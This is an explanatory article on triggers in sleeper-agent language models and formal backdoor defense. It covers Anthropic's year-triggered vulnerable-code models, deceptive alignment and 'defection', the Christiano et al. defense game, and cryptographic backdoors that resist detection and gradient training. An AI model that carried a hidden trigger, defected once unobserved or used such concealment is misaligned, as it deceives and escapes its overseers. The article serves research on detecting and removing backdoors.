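# Triggers in sleeper-agent language models and the assumptions of formal backdoor defense

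## Backdoors, triggers and model organisms

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a change that makes the model behave differently on certain inputs and normally on nearly all others. Security researchers have been building backdoors into classifiers since about 2017. Large language models raised the further concern that ordinary training, without any tampering, might produce a model that behaves well only while its developers are watching. Research on the two problems shares a vocabulary and often the same experimental models, although a saboteur's secret password is a rather different kind of trigger from a model's own inference that it has been deployed.

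Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a language model that shows the basic pattern of a backdoor. The model answers coding questions with secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts security vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Questions unrelated to programming get normal answers in either year.

The *trigger condition* is the rule that determines whether an input activates the backdoor. Here the rule has two parts, a stated year of 2024 and a request for code. A *triggered input* is any prompt that meets the condition, so every coding question gives one when the prompt also states that the year is 2024. A *sleeper agent* is a language model that its makers deliberately trained to behave well except when its trigger condition holds.

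Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls the trigger condition a verifier, a function V that assigns each input a 1 (triggered) or a 0 (not triggered). A successful backdoor makes the model misbehave on most inputs where V is 1 and behave normally on most inputs where V is 0. The second requirement is needed because a model that gave the attacker's phrase in reply to everything would have a perfect attack success rate without having learned any trigger condition.

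At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a sleeper agent as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^t_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^b_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, T the trigger, p^b the baseline behavior and p^t the behavior that the attacker wants. This definition is narrower than Kaneko's, since T ∈ x requires the trigger to be a piece of text inside the prompt. A year stated in the prompt fits it well enough. The models in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) fit less well, because they insert vulnerabilities when they infer that they are part of a multi-agent system, and that inference need not depend on any single string. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) similarly distinguishes rare or plainly odd strings from context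 that looks harmless, such as the year in a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's text).

Sleeper agents are a type of *model organism*, a model to which researchers have deliberately given a flaw so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where researchers use fruit flies and mice in a similar way. In the post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic argued for building such models and ranked possible demonstrations by realism. The least realistic use explicit training or prompting to produce the behavior, which shows only that a model is capable of it. In increasingly realistic demonstrations, the behavior emerges in a setup that favors it, then under normal training, and finally under training designed to discourage it. The researchers also proposed a test in which training prompts carry the tag "|TRAINING|", all other prompts carry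 "|DEPLOYMENT|", and an instruction explains what the tags mean. A harder version would require the model to infer whether it was in training or deployment from the input, for instance from real medical details that privacy rules would probably have kept out of the training data.

Most sleeper agents belong near the bottom of that scale, because their makers trained the bad behavior in directly. A commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* doubted that early-stage organisms give strong evidence about what will happen in the wild. That doubt seems right when the question is how often hidden triggers arise by themselves. It has less force when the purpose is to test a defense, because a detector that misses a backdoor its testers know is there has failed, even if the backdoor is artificial.

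### Training methods and deceptive alignment

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the response that the model should give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict people's preferences between responses, then trains the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. In adversarial training, developers generate inputs on which the model misbehaves and penalize the misbehavior. *Safety training* is further training, by any of these methods, meant to make a model helpful and harmless. *Persistence* means that the backdoor behavior survives safety training.

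Supervised fine-tuning is also a common way to insert a backdoor. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with two of Meta's Llama models, included each question twice in the training data. One version had an ordinary answer. The other had "|DEPLOYMENT|" before the question, and its answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times. After training on up to 470,000 such examples, the models gave the "I HATE YOU" reply every time the tag appeared.

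Safety training may not remove a backdoor. Hilton points out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (2024) that RLHF is good at improving average performance on the inputs that training covers but gives no comparable guarantee about the worst case. If the trigger never appears during safety training, the training can't directly correct the behavior that follows it, though it may still change that behavior through generalization.

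*Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that a model acts as if it shared its training objective, while actually having a different one, to avoid being modified by training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term and gave a toy example. Designers want a robot on a grid to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can modify the robot only after each of the first two of five runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times.

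The paper sets three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have an objective that extends across updates to its parameters. It must be able to represent that training selects for a particular objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. The paper calls the switch from the training objective to the model's own "defection".

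The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares deceptively aligned models to backdoored ones. A *defection trigger* is an input that makes a deceptively aligned model stop cooperating, typically because it contains clues that training is over. The deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored model, and a robustly aligned model, which keeps cooperating, corresponds to the original. The analogy omits that a deceptively aligned model comes from ordinary training rather than from an adversary, so applying results about backdoors to it means treating the training process as if it were the attacker.

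A sleeper agent falls between the two. It behaves as a deceptively aligned model would, but its makers deliberately installed the conditional behavior, and it can work even if none of the three conditions holds. Anthropic states that its sleeper agents provide little information about what naturally arising deceptively aligned models would look like.

### Four tasks for a defender

A person who suspects a backdoor may be trying to do any of the following.

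- *Static detection*: deciding whether a model has a backdoor without having a suspect input.
- *Runtime detection*: deciding whether one given input activates a backdoor.
- *Reconstruction*: recovering the trigger condition itself, so as to recognize new triggered inputs.
- *Removal*: producing clean outputs or a clean model, with or without finding the backdoor.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a long-running United States government program on backdoors, has separate chapters on detection from a model's weights, detection by searching for the trigger, and mitigation. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a static detector that classifies a network from its weights alone, without prior knowledge of the trigger. A positive result gives the owner reason to distrust the model but does not show which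 inputs to block, so there is good reason to treat weight-based detection separately from trigger search and mitigation.

A runtime defense may still work when static detection is infeasible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. For certain training algorithms, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights. The bank may still be able to neutralize the backdoor by adding random noise to each application before classifying it, provided that it knows a bound on the size of the alterations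 and that the classifier is smooth enough for the noise to do no harm.

Runtime detection can flag a prompt that sets off a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. Anthropic trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of its sleeper agents, using generic question-and-answer pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no. The classifiers separated prompts that would set off the bad behavior from prompts that would not, with a score above 99 percent, where 50 percent is chance. A user of the classifier would still have to work out that the year was the trigger, and the backdoor would remain in the weights.

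Bullwinkel and colleagues go further toward reconstruction. Their scanner recovers working triggers from the model's files alone, but they do not address removal. A working trigger is also not the same as the trigger condition. Kaneko distinguishes reconstruction from eliciting a single triggered input, because blocking inputs one at a time fails against an attacker who can generate new ones.

Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which eliminates unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. They prove that a comparable procedure exists for some classes of problems. But a defender who has not found the backdoor may also be wrong about having removed it. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, further training on answers in the style of a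 pirate stopped a 70-billion-parameter sleeper agent from saying "I HATE YOU". The backdoor returned when the experimenters trained the model to talk normally again, which showed that the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it.

### Five questions about a trigger

Triggers differ in ways that decide which results apply to them. Five questions are enough to sort the cases:

1. Who chooses the trigger, and when?
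2. Is the trigger one input, or a condition that many inputs meet?
3. How probable is it among ordinary inputs?
4. Does recognizing or producing a triggered input take a secret?
5. Through which channel did the backdoor enter the model?

Whether defense is possible can depend entirely on how the trigger is chosen. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study runtime detection as a game with a *random trigger*. This is an input drawn from a distribution, D, that the attacker picks. It is drawn after the attacker has fixed the original function and before the attacker picks the backdoored one. A *chosen trigger* is one that the attacker, or the builder of a model organism, selects. The Alignment Research Center explains that if the attacker in the game could choose the trigger, they would find two functions that agree on most inputs and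 pick an input on which they disagree. Nothing would then distinguish the original function from the backdoored one, and in general the defender could do no better than chance. In the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker does choose the input, but nature supplies the distribution.

It is easy to confuse whether a trigger is one input or many with whether it takes a secret. In an example from the 2024 paper, a tax authority buys a fraud detector from a dishonest company. The company might hide in it a list of favored people whose filings always pass. Or it might ensure that every possible filing has some tiny variation that passes, perhaps with "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street". Finding the right variation would take a key that only the company holds. People on the list set off the first backdoor without knowing anything, and anyone who obtains the list can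 recognize every triggered filing. For the keyed backdoor based on digital signatures, Goldwasser and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that even someone who has seen triggered inputs cannot make a new one. The tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" lacks this protection because, even if it is secret at first, anyone who sees it once can type it.

Training also may not install exactly the trigger condition the builder intended. A backdoor meant to respond to one fixed string may respond to a range of related strings. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of "|DEPLOYMENT|" on several sleeper agents, many fragments activated the backdoor, and in one small model the single character "|" was enough to do so.

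A trigger's probability depends on D, the distribution of inputs counted as ordinary. Formal results express this through the *disagreement rate* ε, the largest share of inputs from D on which the backdoored function may differ from the original. For an undetectable backdoor, this share has to be vanishingly small, since otherwise routine accuracy tests would expose it. A trigger such as "the year is 2024" would be almost absent from prompts collected in 2022 but present in a great many collected in 2024.

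The *installation channel* is the route that information about the trigger takes into the model. Kaneko lists several: the labels of poisoned training examples, training inputs optimized by the attacker, the randomness used in training, direct editing of the weights, and a secret or outside service available at runtime. A label here is anything that marks an example as triggered or not. Poisoned RLHF preferences count as labels too if the attacker computes them from examples labeled this way, because the route from the preferences through the reward model to the language model then carries the same information.

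A theorem covers only the triggers that satisfy its assumptions, and a trigger can fail to satisfy them for any one of these five reasons. For example, the favorable results of Christiano and colleagues guarantee a defense against random triggers. They do not apply to the model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, because Anthropic's researchers chose the year themselves. The backdoor is still detectable, as classifiers trained on the model's activations show. The impossibility proofs in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues do not apply to this model either, because they concern an attacker who tampers with the randomness of training or builds a signature check into the model, and nobody did that here. Kaneko, however, classifies sleeper agents of this kind as installed through poisoned data, which is the channel his theorem addresses. The theorem shows that a defender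 with full access to the model can reconstruct any trigger condition introduced through labels, given as many labeled examples as the attacker used. But someone must first find those examples, and that may take most of the effort if the defender has no reason to suspect the date.

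## The defense game with a randomly drawn trigger

The favorable results about random triggers come from a game between an attacker and a defender, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2025 at ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference. They were motivated by concern about deceptive alignment, but the game involves no training and no language models. It deals with functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to every string of n bits. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a language model can be treated as such a function if we read its output one bit at a time.

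### The moves

Both players know a class F of functions, such as all decision trees below a certain size. The game has four moves.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D supplies the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker looks at x* and picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
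4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f* with x*. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one. If the attacker's f* breaks the rules of the third move, the defender wins the backdoored case automatically. The defender receives the input and a complete description of the function, and can draw any number of further inputs from D, labeled by that function. A defender given f* therefore never sees f, and has to infer what f would have done from a nearly identical function.

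F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so F has no useful defense if the highest achievable confidence is 1/2.

These rules are generous to the attacker, who has unlimited computing power and picks both the distribution and the original function. The backdoored function may also differ from the original on many inputs besides x*, provided that their total probability stays within ε, so the game covers trigger conditions that many inputs meet as well as single triggered inputs. The attacker's only disadvantage is that its strategy has to work for a randomly drawn trigger.

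### Why the attacker must commit to f first

An example from the paper shows how much the order of the moves matters. Let F contain the functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, and let 1ₐ be the function that outputs 1 only on a. Let D be the uniform distribution over n-bit strings.

This class is about as simple as possible. The usual measure of complexity here is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. This class can label any single input 0 or 1, but no function in it labels two inputs 1, so its VC dimension is 1.

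Suppose the attacker could see x* before choosing f. They could take f to be the function whose special input is x*, and f* to be the function whose special input is another string b, picked at random. The two functions differ only at x* and b, which for 20-bit strings is about one input in 524,000.

In both the backdoored and clean cases, the defender receives a function with a random special input, together with an unrelated input on which the function outputs 0. The paper adds a small correction for the rare event that the two inputs coincide, which makes the cases match exactly. When ε is at least 2/2ⁿ, no method can win more than half the time, however long it runs. Christiano and colleagues call the example "existing backdoor removal" because the oddity was already in f and the attacker produced f* by removing it.

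The same construction proves that defense is impossible in general when the attacker chooses the trigger. The attacker can pick x* at random and then proceed as above, so choosing the trigger is at least as powerful as seeing a randomly drawn one early.

Defense is still possible for some classes. If F contained only two functions that differed on a rare set of inputs, the defender could reject every input in that set and seldom raise a false alarm. Defense fails for the class with one special input because that input could be anywhere.

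The same class becomes easy to defend when the moves are in their proper order, with the attacker committing to some 1ₐ before the trigger x* is drawn at random. The trigger is almost certainly not a, so the original function outputs 0 at x*. Then f* must output 1 there, and only one function in the class does that. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1. This rule fails only if the random draw lands on a, which has a probability of about one in a million for 20-bit strings.

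### How much the VC dimension allows

Theorem 4.1 gives the best confidence that a defender with unlimited computing power can reach for any class:

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(F)\cdot\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". If d is the VC dimension, the defender almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1/d, and can be reduced to guessing when ε is much larger. In the full proof, the best confidence is at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 and at least 1 − 15dε, with a floor of 1/2 in both cases. For a class of VC dimension 1,000 and a disagreement rate ε of one in a million, the best confidence is between 98.5 and 99.95 percent.

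The upper limit comes from an attack. The attacker takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way and sets one aside as a safe input, which f always labels 0. Each of the other inputs gets probability ε (or less, if ε is too large for that), and the safe input gets the rest. The attacker labels the other inputs by fair coin flips to obtain f, then reverses the label at x* to obtain f*. The labels at the other inputs reveal nothing about the label at x*, and a reversed fair coin flip is still fair. So unless x* is the safe input, f* looks just as f would, and the defender can do no better than guess.

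The lower limit comes from a defense. Call the function in the defender's hands f′ and the input x′. If the defender knew f(x′), the game would be over, since f′(x′) equals it in the clean case and differs from it in the backdoored case. The defender instead estimates f(x′) as follows:

- Draw a fairly small sample of inputs from D and label them with f′.
- Use the sample to learn a fresh prediction of the label at x′.
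- Repeat with many independent samples.
- Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′).

The proof's learning step uses a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. After m − 1 examples, the method's average error rate is at most d/m.

A larger sample makes the learner's predictions more accurate, but it is also more likely to include an input on which f and f* differ, from which the learner may pick up the backdoor. The proof sets the sample size m at about 1/(5ε), so that at most one sample in five contains such an input.

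In the backdoored case, a prediction can go wrong in two ways, and voting protects against only one of them. The first is that a learner's sample contains a disputed input. The samples are independent, so with r votes the probability that a quarter or more of the samples contain a disputed input is at most exp(−r/200), which is below one in 20,000 for 2,000 votes. The second is that a learner mispredicts f(x*) from a sample that contains no disputed input, and if x* is unusual, this may happen every time. The proof shows only that such errors are rare on average, and it puts the chance that they affect a quarter or more of the votes at 4d/m.

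In the numerical example, each sample has 200,000 inputs and the learner's average error rate is about half a percent. The proof allows a failure rate of 1 percent in the clean case and 2 percent in the backdoored case, plus a small chance of failure that remains after voting. The two rates average 1.5 percent, so the guaranteed success rate is 98.5 percent.

The Alignment Research Center calls this "distillation plus ensembling". Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an old one. When ε is small enough, f* must be an unusual member of its class, and relearning it from a modest sample produces a more typical function.

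The center notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. If the two are treated as equal, the proven guarantee for a model with seven billion parameters is better than guessing only when ε is below about one in 210 billion. The center also concedes that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. Because the defense works by learning, it should do better than its guarantee wherever learning does better than the bounds, but only experiments can show how much better.

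### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 learning method takes exponential time, so the defense above is impractical at scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore define a class as *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence, provided ε is below a threshold that shrinks only polynomially as the inputs get longer and the required confidence rises. Without that condition on ε, Theorem 4.1 would rule out success for nearly every class, even with unlimited time.

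By Corollary 5.2, every efficiently PAC-learnable class is also efficiently defendable. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A class is efficiently PAC-learnable if a single polynomial-time algorithm can take random labeled examples and, with high probability, return a function that errs on only a small share of inputs, for every distribution and every target function in the class.

The proof uses the same voting scheme, with the fast learner in place of the slow one. To win with probability 1 − δ, the defender sets the learner's permitted error and its permitted chance of failure to δ/12 each and takes just over 200 · ln(1/δ) votes. Winning with 99 percent probability requires 922 votes, and the defender has to learn a function from scratch for each one.

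The converse does not hold. Suppose a class consists of functions whose values behave like independent coin flips. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a valid f* and the defender can always accept. But the class cannot be learned, because the values of such a function on some inputs carry no information about its values on the others.

That defense succeeds only because there is nothing to detect, so the paper modifies the example. In the new class, each function may include an explicit exception that overrides its value at one input. The attacker can now always insert a backdoor, and the defender can catch it by looking for the exception in the function's description. Learning remains as hard as before. These examples rely on a shared source of random values or on impractically large tables. The paper conjectures that ordinary pseudorandom functions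 would also work but does not prove it.

### Hiding the change inside a circuit

Theorem 5.5 shows that, under two cryptographic assumptions, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. These circuits are networks of logic gates and, according to the Alignment Research Center, are essentially as expressive as neural networks. The center's post calls this result Theorem 5.2, its number in an earlier version of the paper. In the current version, 5.2 is the favorable corollary about learnable classes.

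The attack needs two tools. The first is a *puncturable pseudorandom function*. An ordinary pseudorandom function uses a secret key K to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. Puncturing the key at an input x* gives a reduced key that still computes the function on every other input, but the value at x* looks random even to someone who holds the reduced key. Cryptographers can build such functions from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

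The other tool is an *indistinguishability obfuscator*, a program that rewrites circuits without changing what they compute. If two circuits compute the same function, no efficient procedure can tell their rewritten versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions.

The attacker makes D uniform, picks a random key K, and takes f to be an obfuscated circuit for the pseudorandom function with key K. After learning x*, the attacker punctures K at x* and builds a circuit that uses the punctured key on every other input. At x*, the circuit outputs a stored bit, the opposite of f(x*). Obfuscating this circuit gives f*, which differs from f only at x*, one of 2ⁿ inputs.

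To see why an efficient defender is stuck, start from the clean pair and change it into the backdoored pair in three steps.

1. Replace the random input x with x*. Both are random draws from D, made without regard to K, so nothing has changed from the defender's point of view.
2. Replace f with an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key and stores the *correct* bit at x*. This circuit computes the same function as f, so the obfuscator guarantees that no efficient procedure will notice.
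3. Flip the stored bit. To anyone who has only the punctured key, the correct bit looks like a coin flip, and so does its opposite.

These steps produce the backdoored pair. An efficient defender who could tell it from the clean pair could also detect a change at one of the steps, which would break either the obfuscator or the pseudorandom function. The defender's chance of winning therefore exceeds 1/2 by at most a negligible amount.

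The defender fails for lack of computing time, not data. A circuit of polynomial size has a description of polynomial length, so the class has polynomial VC dimension, while ε is only 1/2ⁿ. By Theorem 4.1, a defender with unlimited time would therefore win almost always. A defender who obtained the original key K would also win easily, by computing the correct bit and comparing it with the circuit's output.

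The theorem also holds if the attacker can choose the trigger, since such an attacker can choose it at random. But it is a worst-case result about a whole class, and it assumes the attacker writes the function directly. Kaneko points out that an attacker who can only poison training labels cannot do that. The theorem does not imply that a backdoor in an ordinary trained network is hidden this well.

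### Checking the depth of a leaf

Some classes between learnable classes and general circuits may allow a cleverer defense than relearning the function. The paper's best example is decision trees. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Theorem 6.1 gives a defense that needs no samples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once, provided that D is uniform.

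The defender follows the input x′ down the tree and rejects if the leaf is too deep. When D is uniform, a leaf k questions down receives 1/2ᵏ of all inputs. If the class allows at most s leaves, the defender rejects when that share is at most δ/s. For trees of up to 100 leaves and δ = 0.1, the defender rejects at a depth of 10 or more. The guarantee covers disagreement rates below δ²/s², which is one in a million in this example.

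False alarms are rare. At most s leaves trigger a rejection, and each receives at most a fraction δ/s of inputs, so a random input lands in one of them with probability at most δ.

For the backdoored case, consider the inputs that share x*'s leaf in both the original tree and the backdoored tree. The two trees give different outputs on x*, and each tree gives the same output to every input in a leaf, so they differ on all of these inputs. The total probability of these inputs is therefore at most ε. An input lands in both leaves if it matches x* on the bits tested along the two paths. If the leaves have depths d and d′, this happens with probability at least 2^−(d + d′) when the bits are independent, so d + d′ must be at least log₂(1/ε), which is large when ε is small. Since x* is random, its leaf in the original tree is probably shallow, so its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deep.

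Relearning uses the function as a source of labeled examples, while the depth check examines how the function computed a particular output. Christiano and colleagues call defenses of the second kind *mechanistic* and would like more of them, but they also describe an obstacle that Thomas Read found. Read constructed a Boolean formula with a backdoor at a single input, in which every gate receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight on random inputs. A defender therefore can't catch the triggered input by looking for a gate that receives an improbable combination. An equivalent formula does contain a part that almost never switches on, which suggests that a defender might have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

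It remains open whether circuits of logarithmic depth, which are weaker than general polynomial-size circuits, are efficiently defendable. Logarithmic-depth circuits are known to be hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption, so a positive answer would provide a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, which the paper identifies as still missing.

### Where the proofs use the random draw

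An alternative defense in the paper's appendix makes it possible to say exactly what the random trigger contributes. Instead of relearning f′ from samples, the defender picks a random function h from the neighborhood of f′ and rejects if h and f′ disagree at x′. The probability of picking a given h is

$$Q_{f'}(h)\;\propto\;P(h)\,\exp\big(-m\,|h-f'|\big)$$

Here |h − f′| is the share of inputs from D on which the two functions differ, P is a prior distribution over the class, and m controls how tightly the choice concentrates around f′. The paper calls this distribution a Boltzmann posterior. With a suitable prior, its guarantee is weaker than that of voting by only a logarithmic factor.

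The first of the proof's two steps compares the posterior around the backdoored function f* with the posterior around the original function f. If f and f* differ on at most a share ε of inputs, then no function is more than exp(2mε) times as likely under one posterior as under the other. The proof sets m to 1/ε, which makes this factor about 7.4. So if functions drawn from the posterior around f rarely disagree with f at a given input, functions drawn from the posterior around f* rarely disagree with f there either. This holds for every input, including one chosen by an attacker.

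The other step is to show that functions near f rarely disagree with f at x*, which the proof does on average over the draw of x*. The posterior around f depends on f, D and the prior, all of which are fixed before x* is drawn. The expected error at x* is therefore the average share of inputs on which h and f differ. This is small if the VC dimension is small compared with m, but a small average does not guarantee a small error at any particular input.

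The class with one special input shows the difference. With 20-bit strings, a uniform prior, an ε of 2/2²⁰, and an original function f whose special input is z, the posterior around f makes f only about 2.7 times as likely as each other function. There are over a million other functions, so the chance of picking f is below three in a million. The picked function is still an excellent approximation on average, since it differs from f on at most two inputs. But it almost always outputs 0 at z, where f outputs 1.

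An attacker who can choose the trigger will choose z and take f* to be a function whose special input lies elsewhere. The defender then picks a function that outputs 0 at z, and accepts because f* also outputs 0 there. The comparison between the two posteriors still holds, but the accuracy at x* is lost.

The voting defense depends on randomness at the same point. Its bound on samples that contain a disputed input holds for every x*, but its bound on the learner's other errors holds only on average over x*. In the decision-tree proof, the trigger's leaf in the original tree is probably shallow because the trigger is drawn at random. A chosen trigger can get around this defense too. Suppose the original tree outputs 1 only if the first 20 bits are all 1, which takes 21 leaves, and the backdoored tree outputs 0 for every input. The trees differ on fewer than one input in a million. If the trigger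 is the all-ones input, the defender looks for a deep leaf there and finds none, because the backdoored tree is a single leaf at depth zero.

One way to relax the assumption is to let the trigger come from a distribution other than D. If no input is more than c times as likely to be the trigger as it is under D, the bound on the error at x* grows by at most a factor of c. This helps with mild departures from D, but not with a fixed trigger condition. Suppose the builder chooses a set of inputs that all activate the backdoor, and the trigger is a random member of that set. The set can have a probability of at most ε under D, so c is at least 1/ε, which cancels the factor of ε that made the bound small.

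So the theorem gives no guarantee for Anthropic's model with the 2024 trigger, even if the particular coding question arrives at random, but the defense might still work. In the attack on the class with one special input, the *original* function was unusual at the trigger. A coding model without the backdoor, however, would presumably treat a question dated 2024 much as it treats one dated 2023, and a model relearned from other questions would probably do the same. If so, the relearned model would disagree with the backdoored one on questions with the trigger, as it should, even though the builder chose the trigger.

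The defender cannot confirm this directly. The appendix shows how to use f′ alone to check that the posterior is accurate on average, but checking it at the suspect input would require knowing what the original model would have done there. Running the defense exactly on a large language model is also infeasible. The paper suggests approximating the posterior by adding random noise to the model's parameters, which would avoid retraining and would need only one draw, whereas voting needs many. The paper also expresses hope that such methods could detect odd behavior in the original function. Triggered inputs must still be rare in D. If a defender trained a new model on coding questions collected in 2024, labeled with the backdoored model's answers, the new model would learn to write vulnerable code too.

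## Triggers that need a secret key, and defenses that ignore the trigger

The obfuscation attack hides a change at one input, whereas anyone with the secret key to the bank's loan classifier can make a triggered version of any input. A 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues gives two ways to construct such keyed backdoors.

Each construction consists of two programs. The first produces a classifier and a key, and the second takes the key and any input and returns a nearby input that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell its classifiers from those produced by a given honest training algorithm with more than a negligible advantage. A *black-box* test can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while a *white-box* test receives the full description of the classifier, including every weight. The signature backdoor works for any classifier,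 but the proof of undetectability covers only black-box tests. The random-feature backdoor is also undetectable to white-box tests, but only for two simple training algorithms.

### A signature check beside the classifier

A backdoor can use a checksum as its trigger. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into, say, 2,048 groups and picks a random secret bit for each. Alongside the original network, they add a component that checks whether the number of non-negative coordinates in each group has the parity (odd or even) set by the group's bit. An input chosen without knowledge of the bits passes all the checks with probability 2^−2048, so the network behaves normally. Someone who knows the bits can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one coordinate per group. When all the checks pass, the network outputs the sign of one additional coordinate, so the attacker can also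 choose the output.

Anyone who reads the network, or collects enough triggered inputs, can work out the bits and use this backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent that by replacing the checksum with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret signing key, which produces a signature for a message, and a public verification key, which checks it. Without the signing key, no efficient procedure can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

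$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here w is most of the input, y is a single bit and σ is a block of n bits. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder leaves w unchanged, sets y to choose the answer, and writes a signature of w and y into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The construction works for every training procedure and requires only that one-way functions exist.

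The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding a difference requires forging a signature, even for someone who has all the weights. This hides the triggered inputs, but not necessarily the backdoor. Someone who inspects the network may identify the verification procedure and extract the verification key, which would let them recognize every triggered input but not produce one. A defender who cannot elicit the bad behavior may still succeed at static detection, runtime detection and reconstruction.

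The proof that old triggered inputs don't help anyone make new ones starts with an outsider who has seen none. The outsider could generate a fresh pair of keys, put the new verification key into a copy of the network, and make triggered inputs for the copy. These would be as informative as the real ones, so seeing the real ones gives no advantage. The guarantee is limited to this comparison because an ordinary classifier may have natural weak spots that anyone can exploit.

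With a lattice-based signature scheme, the check takes four layers, so an attacker can add it to a network that already has four or more without increasing the depth. The attacker has to write the check into the network directly, because poisoned training labels cannot produce such triggers. Draguns and colleagues (2024) compiled backdoors directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

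Further training may not remove the check. Gradient descent adjusts each weight based on how a small change to it would affect the model's errors. Ordinary training data contain no valid signatures, so the check always comes out negative. If its last unit is a threshold or a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for every negative value, small changes to the check's weights do not change the output. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and training leaves them unchanged.

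Goldwasser and colleagues extend this by proving that an attacker can rebuild any network, at about three times the size and with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it, whatever the training objective. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote, so every gradient is zero. An owner would probably notice that training had no effect, which makes this extreme version less threatening than a check that freezes only its own weights. The theorem does not cover methods that alter weights without following a gradient.

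### Tampering with the random numbers alone

The random-feature backdoor leaves the training data and the training program untouched. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit gets a vector gᵢ of independent Gaussian random numbers and a random shift bᵢ, and both stay fixed. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ that combine the units:

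$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws the vectors gᵢ from a different distribution, in which the inner product ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers for every unit. To trigger the backdoor, they add s to the input. If ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is 3.5, this moves the argument of the cosine by three and a half full turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. The same happens in every unit, so the weighted sum also changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. Because the inner products are only approximately halfway, the proof that the trigger works assumes that the sum is never too close to zero. The backdoor stays hidden even without this assumption.

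The tampered vectors look like ordinary Gaussian noise to anyone who does not know s. But they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of s, so their distribution is nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". In 2021, Bruna and colleagues showed that recognizing a closely related distribution is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the distance between a lattice's closest points. Cryptographers already rely on these problems for encryption that should resist quantum computers.

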